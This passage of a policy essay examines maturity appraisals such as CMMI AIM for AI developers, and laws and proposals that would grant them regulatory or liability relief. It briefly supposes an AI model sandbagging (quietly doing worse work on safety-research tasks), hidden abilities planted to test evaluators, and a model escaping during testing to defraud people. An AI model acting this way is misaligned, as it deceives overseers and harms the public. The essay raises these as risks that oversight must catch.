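ISACA says a firm adds the optional domains if it considers them relevant to its business objectives. A developer could therefore earn an AIM rating without being appraised on the Safety domain, although appraisers might see some safety work when they review risk management.

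The Safety domain covers the safety of both the AI product and society, and aims to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. That could easily include harm from an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. But AIM appraisers use CMMI's established methods, adapted for AI, so presumably, like the Australians who appraised safety with +SAFE, they can judge whether a firm manages hazards but not whether its product is safe.

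The guidance comes from a working group whose members mostly know AI as a business tool. IBM Consulting sponsored the group. The CMMI Institute's *Acknowledgements* lists consultants, lead appraisers, and staff of BAE Systems, KPMG and Morgan Stanley among its members, but nobody from a leading AI laboratory.

### The pilot and the first Level 5

Three organisations went through pilot appraisals: IBM Consulting, the Indian IT company Infosys, and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), an American contractor. GTSC's account is the most useful because it describes what was wrong. The firm told ISACA in an interview that it had found AI "everywhere at GTSC and nowhere at the organizational level". Teams used AI tools effectively, but nobody checked across the company whether teams protected its data or had approval for the tools. GTSC then appointed a chief AI officer, issued its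 first company-wide AI security policy and began to cover AI in its quality audits.

GTSC advises other firms to use assessments to find gaps, and to treat the findings as warnings about risk rather than grades. Humphrey hoped firms would use assessments this way. Following this advice may become harder for GTSC itself, which plans to seek an AIM rating in 2027.

Infosys chose eight of the 31 practice areas for its pilot. They included risk management, security and data management, but none was specifically about safety. The CMMI Institute's *Infosys Drives Global AI Innovation, Quality and Governance with CMMI AIM* (2026) reports that testing teams beat their productivity target by more than 22%. For one healthcare client, the effort needed to build software fell by 15–20%, and the time to resolve support requests fell by half. These are gains from using AI, and Infosys might have achieved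 most of them without an appraisal.

ISACA says the pilot confirmed that appraisers can apply AIM reliably and consistently, but it gives no figures. To test that claim, two teams would have to appraise the same firm independently, as in the early trial of CMMI.

In November 2026 Infosys (2026) announced that it was the first organisation to reach AIM Level 5. Lagonsin (2026), in *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5*, reports that the appraisers sampled more than 1,000 projects. The median in the old CMM appraisals was four, so it is much less likely that a few showpiece projects decided this result. The rating covers how Infosys uses AI in software engineering and services for clients. The CMMI Institute's earlier case study listed the scope of the 2026 appraisal as Development, Security and Data, but not Safety.

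The CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* page promises "independent appraisal", but Infosys, the first firm to receive the top rating, and Benchmarked, the consultancy that appraised it, both had close ties to the scheme. Benchmarked had taken part in the pilot, and one of its directors belonged to the working group. Infosys says it contributed to both the content and the assessment method. Few people know a new scheme well, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and it doesn't show that the rating is wrong.

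No frontier AI developer appears to have announced an AIM appraisal. IBM comes closest, since it was among the AI developers that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. But the pilot covered IBM's consulting business, and a rating for one organisational unit is little evidence about another that trains AI models.

### One safety test at five levels

A developer that has trained a new AI model may want to know, before release, whether the model could help criminals break into company networks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a developer should proceed. The developer first states how much risk it will accept, such as a 10% chance per year that the model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then works out, step by step, how an attack could happen.

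It derives two thresholds from these scenarios, one for a measure of danger, such as the AI model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for a measure of protection, such as the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block. If the danger score passes its threshold, the developer must meet the protection threshold before releasing the model.

The table applies the CMM's five levels to this work. It is an illustration and not part of CMMI AIM.

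| Level | What an appraiser would find | What would stay unknown about the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scattered notes from whichever researchers had time to run tests | Whether they tested the version that went on sale |
| 2 | A plan with dates, staff and a budget; a record of the exact version tested; a check that the planned tests took place | Whether those tests would reveal the danger |
| 3 | One company standard with written attack scenarios, thresholds fixed in advance, trained testers and reviews of test designs | Whether criminals could use a method that no scenario includes |
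| 4 | Figures on how much results vary between runs and testers, and on how often testers find abilities planted on purpose | Whether real abilities are as easy to find as planted ones |
| 5 | Records of dangerous abilities that tests missed, the causes, and trials of better tests | What this AI model can do that no earlier one could |

A developer at Level 1 might have brilliant researchers but would have no dependable record of what they had found. At Level 3, a developer would find it harder to move a threshold after seeing an inconvenient result, because staff would know the previous threshold and documents would record it.

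But a developer can follow a good-looking procedure and still get a badly misleading result. Suppose the procedure gives the AI model one attempt at each hacking task, and it succeeds 5% of the time. Its score is well below a threshold of 20%. A criminal can keep trying, and if each attempt at any task has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts will succeed on

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of the tasks. The appraiser would correctly report that the staff followed the procedure and the score stayed below the threshold. Noticing the problem takes someone who understands hacking and AI, and who is free to question the test itself.

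Measurement at Level 4 would help with some of this. The developer could secretly train 20 copies of an AI model to have a hidden ability and see how many its testers catch. If they catch 18, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Few developers would have evidence this good about their own tests. But the estimate applies to abilities that engineers knew how to plant, and an ability that emerged during ordinary training might be harder to find.

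### Which software practices carry over

Much of what appraisers check at a software company, such as version control, matters just as much at an AI developer. If a developer tests an AI model on 1 March, trains it for another two weeks and then releases it, the test results are for a different model from the one released. An AI model's abilities also depend on the instructions, software tools and safeguards around it, so the developer has to record the versions of these too. An appraiser can compare the test and release records without judging how dangerous the model is.

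Incident handling is also fairly easy to examine. An appraiser can pick several reports of misuse, check how long staff took to respond, and ask whether the same problem came back. Incident handling at many companies seems to need much improvement. Dotan and colleagues cite research in which 76% of large companies in 2022 reported some commitment to AI ethics, or staff or public work devoted to it, but only 2% reported keeping a log of AI incidents. Some of the others may have kept one without reporting it.

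Software security practices are also relevant to AI safety, because a thief who copies an AI model can remove its safeguards. Appraisers can check who has access to the model's files and how quickly people lose that access when they leave the firm. An outsider can learn from this whether the firm looks after its security, but finding out whether a skilled attacker could get in requires testing the defences.

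A good appraisal could reveal even more about who has the power to stop a release. Campos and colleagues want each major risk to have a named owner, the board to oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and an independent audit team to challenge them. An organisation chart can show all three without showing whether they work in practice. Appraisers who interview staff in confidence can ask whether the risk owner has ever delayed a release, and what happened to the last person who objected to one.

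Appraisers can also check whether a developer keeps its promises. If its published policy requires a certain test before every major release, they should look first at the release with the tightest deadline, when staff would have been most tempted to skip the test. Gaps in the records can reveal such a lapse, as they did in California's court project. An outsider who tests only the finished AI model would probably miss it.

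### Behaviour that nobody specified

A traditional software team starts with requirements and checks whether the program meets them. AI developers also write down how they want their models to behave, and use these descriptions in training. But a model learns from large amounts of data and can acquire abilities that nobody asked for, so its developers then have to find out what it can do.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer can manage every requirement it has written down and still have left out an important one. This gap is worrying because process maturity seems to help less when requirements are incomplete.

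Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. They give the example of AI models that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only if it had learned the necessary facts in training, but a model with this ability can pick them up from documents the user supplies. An appraiser can confirm that red-teaming took place and that the testers had enough time and expertise. The appraiser would have to examine the model itself to find out whether the testers missed something, or whether the model works as hard in one setting as in another. If a model quietly did worse work on tasks that looked like safety research, for example, a review of the company's procedures would probably not reveal it.

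### Methods and data that go out of date

Process maturity takes years to build, but AI developers can change how they train and test their models within months. If a company spends two years getting everyone to follow one testing standard, the test may be obsolete by the time everyone uses it consistently.

A maturity model can allow for this by requiring firms to review their methods without prescribing which ones to use. Firms at Level 5 are also expected to try new technology. But appraisers still need some idea of good practice. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so fast. Appraisers who rely on the methods accepted when they trained may mark down a developer for using a better one.

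Rapid change also weakens the statistics behind Levels 4 and 5. A developer that releases a major AI model every three months needs five years to collect 20 points for a control chart, and the early points will come from systems it no longer sells. It could chart individual test runs instead, since it may carry out thousands for each model. That would help keep testing consistent, but the next model could still be very different from the last.

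Campos and colleagues think developers can do some forecasting, because performance often improves predictably with more computing power. A developer could use such trends to prepare safeguards before training finishes. Forecasting works less well when a new ability appears, such as reading long documents, because developers cannot use a trend in one kind of danger to predict another.

Comparing each AI model with its predecessor also moves the baseline with every release. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers use different baselines to judge added risk, and that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in total risk. If a rule allowed each new model to be at most 10% riskier than the last, an appraiser could find complete records and no violations for ten releases, even though risk had grown to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

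### Disasters too rare to chart

Control charts work well for code inspections because defects are common, but nobody can wait for a series of catastrophes to learn whether an AI developer's process is under control. A record without catastrophes is also weaker evidence that the process is under control than one might expect.

If each release has a probability p of causing a disaster, and the releases are independent, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record cannot rule out at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

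(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 100 releases without a disaster, it gives an upper limit of about 3% on the chance of a disaster per release. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster.

Even this assumes that every release is equally risky. If newer AI models are more capable, a hundred harmless older ones may be weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

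Other industries set limits far too strict to check from a track record alone. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. By the rule of three, a power company would need about 30,000 plant-years without a death to show from its record that it met this limit. In American aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion flight hours.

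Besides counting disasters, engineers in these industries trace the ways a system could fail, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results, as Campos and colleagues describe. They can often do this because they have long experience of how pumps, valves and other parts break. AI developers can also divide a possible attack into steps, but many of their probabilities have to come from expert judgement. An appraiser can check that the experts documented their estimates well, but the estimates may still be wrong by a factor of ten.

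Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI developers set limits on what a model can do, not on the likelihood and severity of harm. Capabilities are easier to measure, but risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves, so two developers could keep to the same limit and create very different risks.

A developer can collect more data by tracking smaller incidents, such as attempts to get around its safeguards. These incidents are worth studying, but they may not follow the same trend as disasters. Similarly, Hewlett-Packard's serious defects fell much less than its defects overall.

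### When tests of the AI model are weak

These problems could also be a reason to pay more attention to the developer. If nobody can test an AI model thoroughly, evidence about the people who made it may be among the best available. The SEI made a similar argument when it told defence buyers that a contractor's past products were a poor guide to a novel system.

Organisational evidence can also help an outsider interpret a test result. Suppose 10% of new AI models are dangerous, and safe ones always pass the developer's tests. A careful developer's tests catch 80% of the dangerous models, and a careless developer's catch 20%. If both announce that their latest model has passed, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 2% for the careful developer and 8% for the careless one.

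| Developer | Share of dangerous AI models its tests catch | Chance that an AI model which passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2.2% |
| Careless | 20% | 8.2% |
| Careful, but facing a danger that nobody knows how to test for well | 25% | 7.7% |

The same announcement leaves almost four times as much risk when it comes from the careless developer. An appraisal that could distinguish the careless developer from the careful one would be very useful, even if the appraisers never examined the AI model.

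The last row shows where this argument weakens. Tests may be poor because a developer has neglected good methods, and an appraisal helps a great deal with that. But if good methods do not exist, careful and careless developers are almost equally likely to miss the danger, and a high rating for testing could make a buyer or regulator too confident.

After release, a developer that watches for misuse, listens to its critics and can withdraw an AI model within an hour may prevent much of the harm that its tests failed to predict. Appraisers could ask for a withdrawal drill and time it. This protection is much weaker if the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies.

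The appraisers' detailed findings would be more useful for these purposes than a level from 1 to 5. If a developer tested the version it released but had no working plan for withdrawing it, a single grade might not show either fact. An AIM rating that left out the Safety domain might not cover the testing or the withdrawal plan.

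## Proposals to give AI developers relief for good safety processes

No law yet gives an AI developer regulatory relief for reaching a graded maturity level. Existing laws and proposals set simpler conditions, either following a recognised framework or passing an outside assessment. Some reduce the risk of fines, others protect developers from lawsuits, and a few suspend rules altogether.

Two of the proposals come from researchers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers and that certification protect developers from some lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking certification to a cap on liability.

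| Law or proposal | What earns relief | What the developer gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | Following a recognised risk framework | A defence against state penalties | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signing the code and keeping to it | Simpler proof of compliance, perhaps lower fines | Published in July 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act | An approved plan for managing a product's risks | Temporary waivers of federal rules | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 |
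| California's SB 813, first version | A certificate from a private body | Protection from most claims for injury and damage | Amended in 2025 |
| SB 813 as signed | A voluntary audit | Evidence to show a court | Signed in September 2026 |
| Ball | A certificate with yearly audits | Protection from claims over users' misuse | Proposal |
| Kierans and colleagues | Federal certification | A cap on liability | Proposal |

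### Relief for following a framework

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. The attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, according to Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025).

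A company also has a defence if it "substantially" complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Law firms disagree about whether compliance alone is enough. DLA Piper (2025) treats it as a defence in itself, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* interprets the law as also requiring the company to have discovered the violation itself, for example through a risk review. The narrower reading seems to fit the wording better, because the passage DLA Piper quotes ends with "an internal review process", which makes most sense as a way of discovering a violation.

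On the broad reading, a company with good paperwork could escape a penalty for a violation it never noticed. On the narrow reading, Texas rewards companies for looking for problems and finding them. The attorney general can check whether a company did that in a particular case, without relying on a general judgement of how well the company works.

Nobody has to assess the company beforehand. The legal publisher Best Lawyers points out that the Act does not require companies to keep records, but the attorney general can demand details of training data, performance and safeguards, so a company without records would have little to support its defence.

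"Substantially" is also hard to define. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted that NIST's cybersecurity catalogue lists about 1,000 detailed controls and that AI had no equivalent. Writing before NIST published its guidance on generative AI, they warned that a framework built around broad activities makes it difficult to judge whether a company has covered every threat.

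The European Union offers similar relief. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice and use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The relief is modest because the duties still apply.

The SANDBOX Act, a bill from Senator Ted Cruz, would go further by letting a company ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that impede an AI product. The company would have to describe the product's risks and how it would manage them. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The company would earn this relief with a plan for one product, so officials would not need to rate the whole organisation. But the waiver could cover rules that protect the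 product's users, which would make mistakes more harmful. Texas has a smaller version that lets companies test AI systems without the usual licences if they share information with the state.

### How California's liability shield shrank

The first version of California's SB 813 was the most generous of these schemes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 813* (2025), describes private bodies, approved by the attorney general, that would certify AI models and applications. Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become one of these bodies, sponsored the bill.

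If a certified AI application steers a delivery robot into a pedestrian, who then sues the developer, the version of the bill determines how much the certificate helps the developer.

| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit | What the pedestrian has to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Show that the developer meant to do wrong |
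| April 2025 amendments | The court presumes that the developer took due care | Bring evidence that it did not |
| Law signed in September 2026 | One piece of evidence among others | Prove the case in the ordinary way |

The first reduction in legal protection was much larger than the second. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of care that contrary evidence can rebut may not have changed the outcome of many cases.

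Legislators also changed what the bodies would examine. In the first version, the bodies would certify that developers took "heightened care", but the committee found it unclear whether the certificate applied to the developer or the product. The April amendments specified individual models and applications. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines an audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems, which shifts the focus back to the organisation.

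For a few months in 2026, the bill had something close to graded levels. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version with two standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law requires, and an "advanced safety standard" would have recognised AI systems that went substantially beyond it. The bill attached no legal benefit to the higher standard, and amendments on 24 August removed both standards.

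The final law requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". Developers don't have to hire one, but if they do and are later sued, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law together with a second bill that creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

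BSA (2026), a software trade association, opposed even this. It argued that companies would feel pressure to buy audits in case of a lawsuit, and that nobody could tell which standards a court should use. It wanted the law to state that going without an audit is not proof of negligence. The complaint about unclear standards is fair, but American courts could already consider such evidence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none. A court can therefore find a company negligent even if the company followed common industry practice, and a respected voluntary standard can help show what reasonable care would have been.

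### Audits as a duty

While California was removing the reward from SB 813, Illinois made outside audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a law of 6 July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows in a second stage, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

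The auditors are allowed to see everything they reasonably need. They must report departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. State officials can read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary. Passing the audit earns the developer no exemption, so it has less reason to make its processes look better than they are. A bad report could still lead to enforcement or embarrassment.

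US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill in June 2026 that would require an audit every six months by a licensed verifier, who would also judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a market of such verifiers, according to a press release from Fathom (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot, Fathom announced. The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, Lawfare reports. Critics fear that the industry would capture such an organisation.

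The closest thing to a graded scheme for frontier developers grades the audit instead of the developer. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, proposed four "AI assurance levels", which range from an audit of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. A higher level means that outsiders can put more trust in the findings, whether they are good or bad. A maturity level combines how well a firm works with how much evidence the appraisers saw, so a low level could mean that the firm works badly or only that there was too little evidence. A regulator that wanted to offer relief could separate the two by requiring good findings from an audit thorough enough to support them.

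### Ball's case for private governance

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, notes that lawsuits are America's default way of governing frontier AI. If someone uses an AI model to harm a third party, a court may have to decide whether the model's developer should have prevented the harm. He thinks courts are badly suited to the job.

Ball mainly argues that AI resembles the telephone network or the electricity supply. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, because people can misuse phones in so many ways that no company could pay for all the harm. Intelligence has even more uses. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything buyers did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to stay in the business.

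Ball also has practical objections. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first safety standards, in whichever case reached them first. People also tend to sue the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. An American victim would find Anthropic by far the easiest company to sue, whoever was at fault. Only about half the money defendants pay in such cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

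In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer chooses one and submits to an audit every year. While it holds a certificate, nobody can sue it over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during testing and began to defraud people.

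Developers might choose the most lenient certifying body. To give them a reason to avoid lax ones, Ball would let the commission withdraw a careless body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. But if one body certified five of the eight leading developers and overlooked serious misconduct at one of them, withdrawing its licence would expose the other four to lawsuits because of another developer's misconduct, and the commission might well hesitate. Ball accepts that the measure is blunt and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct, so it would do little about a body that is slightly too lenient every year.

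### The case against immunity

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis makes the best case against such relief. The risk of having to pay for an accident gives a company a reason to look for dangers every day, and once a certificate removes that risk, the company has a reason to do only what the certifier requires. The committee gives the example of a firm that notices serious faults in the certified software driving its cars but still puts the cars on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the first version of SB 813, the pedestrian's family could have recovered damages from the firm or the developer only if the misconduct was intentional.

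Certifiers who compete for customers would also be tempted to lower their standards, and the bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its status. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such cases, added that immunity was unnecessary, because a developer whose certification really showed it had been careful could present that evidence in court and win. This is a strong argument, because immunity would then change the outcome mainly when a certified developer had been careless. But immunity would also spare careful developers the cost of proving their care in court, and legal costs are a large part of Ball's complaint.

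Some of this criticism applies to the bill more than to Ball's proposal. The bill protected companies that used certified AI as well as those that made it, and its only exception was for intentional wrongdoing. Ball's shield covers only users' misuse and excludes gross negligence. But the central objection still applies to both. A developer that cut back its monitoring of users a month after its audit would probably be guilty of ordinary carelessness rather than gross negligence, so it would keep its protection until the certifier noticed.

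The disagreement is largely about how much control a developer has over misuse. Kierans and colleagues point out that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm that intruders cause if the plant's security was inadequate. A developer whose model could have refused to explain how to make a weapon seems more like that operator than like a phone company. A developer whose model is used to polish a fraudulent email is more like the phone company, because it can hardly tell that email from an honest one. A shield could treat the two cases differently.

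Kierans and colleagues take their cap from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Ball suggests, as one option, protecting developers only when damage stays below a figure such as $500 million. These limits have opposite effects when damage is very large. Suppose both are set at $500 million and a disaster costs $10 billion. Under the cap, the developer pays 5% of the damage. Under Ball's threshold, it loses its protection and may owe everything, though it can't pay more than it and its insurers have. Ball's version therefore keeps more of the incentive to prevent catastrophes, while the cap makes the risk easier to insure.

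### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue separately that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Earlier bills covered any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, usually 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below that threshold but outdid many larger ones at maths and coding because it spent longer reasoning about each question.

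A law that applies to models must also define when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a strict definition would create excessive paperwork and a loose one would miss important changes. Companies change more slowly than models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for illustration, a law covering any firm that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which would exempt start-ups.

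They also argue that many of the dangers come from within the company. An employee might sabotage its safety tests or steal its methods, and a faulty AI model might help train its successors. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, what a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

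A developer might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that small developers not covered by the law could cause great harm if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper AI models. They reply that the leading companies would still need special attention, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

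This is a good argument for examining developers, but it does not justify examining their models less. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the rules should require, and they expect some requirements to concern models. If a developer can become dangerous overnight, as a bank can, last year's audit is also a poor reason to relax this year's checks. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, contends that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

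### The four inferences again

Relief for a rating depends on four inferences, and each kind of scheme puts them under different strain.

| Inference | Following a framework | Passing an outside assessment | Reaching a graded level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners saw how the firm really works | Nobody looks unless the state investigates | Depends on access and independence | The same, with more to gain from a good show |
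| The result is a fair summary | "Substantial" compliance is vague | A pass can hide weaknesses that a report would show | A single number hides more, and small disagreements can change it |
| Good practice yields safe AI models | Unproven | Unproven, unless the assessors also test the models | Unproven for every step up the scale |
| Outsiders may check less | A small risk if only a fine is at stake | Depends on what they stop checking | Needs evidence on how much less at each level |

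The Texas defence looks weakest in the first row, but it requires little from the other three. Waiving a state fine is a small concession, and on the narrow reading the company must have found the violation itself. A certificate that blocks lawsuits needs much better evidence because it covers more serious harm and deprives victims of compensation.

A graded scheme gives firms a reason to keep improving, whereas a firm that has passed a pass-or-fail test gains nothing from doing better. This was the appeal of California's advanced standard. But a regulator that gave more relief at Level 4 than at Level 3 would need to know that Level 4 developers cause less harm, and nobody has data on that. The regulator could encourage improvement more safely by publishing the assessment findings and keeping the legal rules the same for everyone.

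### When relief is worth it

Suppose a regulator normally reviews each new AI model before release and considers waiving this for highly rated developers. The waiver adds risk only if the model has a serious flaw that the review would have caught. So

expected added harm = q × d × H,

where q is the chance that a rated developer's AI model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the review would catch it, and H is the harm it would otherwise cause.

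Suppose q is 2%, d is 50% and H is $1 billion. The expected added harm is then 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million per model. If skipping the review saves $3 million, relief isn't worth it. Relief would break even if q fell to $3 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion), or 0.6%. These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Assumption | Expected added harm | Is a $3 million saving worth it? |
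|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $10 million | No |
| Only 0.5% of models have a serious flaw | $2.5 million | Yes |
| The review catches 10% of flaws | $2 million | Yes |
| A flaw causes $100 million of harm | $1 million | Yes |
| A flaw causes $10 billion of harm | $100 million | No |
| A flaw causes $10 billion of harm and the review catches 10% | $20 million | No |

Relief therefore makes the most sense when the possible harm is modest or the review is nearly useless. In the second case, the regulator should first ask whether it could improve the review. When the harm could be enormous, even a poor review is worth keeping.

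Relief can also make people safer. If a review delays urgent fixes by ten days, and each day of delay causes $800,000 of expected harm, waiving the review prevents $8 million of harm. With the $3 million saving, the benefits total $11 million, slightly more than the $10 million of added harm. But the regulator would do better to exempt only urgent fixes and keep reviewing new models, which would prevent most of the $8 million of harm without adding the $10 million. Before granting broad relief for its safety benefits, a regulator should check whether a narrow exemption would provide the same benefits.

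Liability relief needs a different calculation because lawsuits come after the harm, and the threat of them works by making developers careful. If a liability shield saves a developer $3 million a year and a disaster would cost $1 billion, the shield does more harm than good once it raises the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure. The developer gets the savings while other people bear the harm, so a developer's eagerness to join such a scheme doesn't show that it is a good idea.

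### Designing relief that could work

The calculation suggests that a regulator should waive only what the appraisal covers and go on reviewing each model. In the formula, d is the chance that the review catches a flaw that the appraisal missed. That chance may be small if the appraisers have already examined the same thing. Suppose they have checked how a developer controls access to its models' files, and reading the same material again would catch only 5% of the remaining flaws. With the other figures unchanged, skipping the second reading adds $1 million of expected harm and saves $3 million, so it is worth doing. The regulator should still test what a new AI model can do, because the appraisers never looked at that. This approach fits what the FDA learned from its software pilot.

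At least one leading developer has asked for stricter review of its models. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier AI to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases, using criteria it has not specified. Developers would value an exemption from such blocking very highly, so they would have a strong motive to look good in any appraisal that earned one.

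It therefore matters who pays the assessors. California lets developers pay them market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. That stops a developer from buying a single good report, but the assessor still has a reason to please the developer in order to get future work. An assessor that charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years stands to lose $9 million in later fees if a harsh first report drives the client away. A regulator could remove this pressure by collecting a levy from all developers and assigning the assessors itself. Ball would object that private bodies compete and improve because developers are free to choose among them. The regulator could still license several bodies with different methods and assign one to each developer, though this would do less to keep prices down.

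Independent investigations can also require expensive computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack in which an OpenAI model took part. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators used an AI model from the same family as the one involved. A company that can supply or withhold the means of investigating it has some influence over how thorough the investigation is, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 include government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would help.

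Under the same proposals, an evaluator would see the unredacted version of the developer's report on its own risks, have access to its most capable AI models and get answers to reasonable questions. The evaluator would then publish a review, including its opinion of what the developer removed from the public version. It would have to protect trade secrets and national security, but could otherwise publish its concerns freely. Under California's law, the assessor does the redacting, at least in the yearly reports on its own methods that it sends to the state. It must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years.

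Delay can be as damaging as redaction. If a developer releases a new AI model every three months and can hold back each report for three months, the public will always be reading about the previous model. A scheme that offers relief should therefore set a short limit on delays and let the evaluator warn the regulator immediately about a serious danger.

Relief should also expire, and a fixed date is not enough, because a developer may replace its model several times during a one-year certificate. The first version of SB 813 sensibly required certifiers to define how large an update could be before the product needed a new certificate. Relief could likewise lapse when a developer's tests reveal a major new ability, the developer changes its safety policy, or a serious incident occurs. The regulator should be able to suspend relief immediately and hear the developer's appeal afterwards.

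Random checks are worth keeping because they deter developers from neglecting whatever they think nobody will examine, and because they show how often rated developers' AI models have flaws. If the regulator in the example fully reviews one in five releases from rated developers, the expected added harm falls from $10 million to $8 million per release, but the saving also falls by a fifth, to $2.4 million, so relief still isn't worthwhile.

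Even so, the regulator would learn slowly. If each review catches half of all flaws, the regulator would need about 1,000 reviews in a row that found nothing to be 95% confident that q is below the break-even point of 0.6%. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If ten of them each released four major AI models a year and the regulator reviewed every one, 1,000 reviews would take 25 years. So for the most dangerous flaws, a regulator could not show from experience that relief was safe, though it could for smaller and more frequent problems, such as late incident reports or safeguards that users easily get around.

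This is a reason to introduce relief in stages. The regulator could first run a shortened review alongside the full one, as the FDA did with its mock packages. It could then waive the least important checks for some developers before others, in random order, and compare how many minor faults turned up in each group. The comparison would be rough with so few developers, but better than granting relief to all of them at once, which would leave no comparison group.
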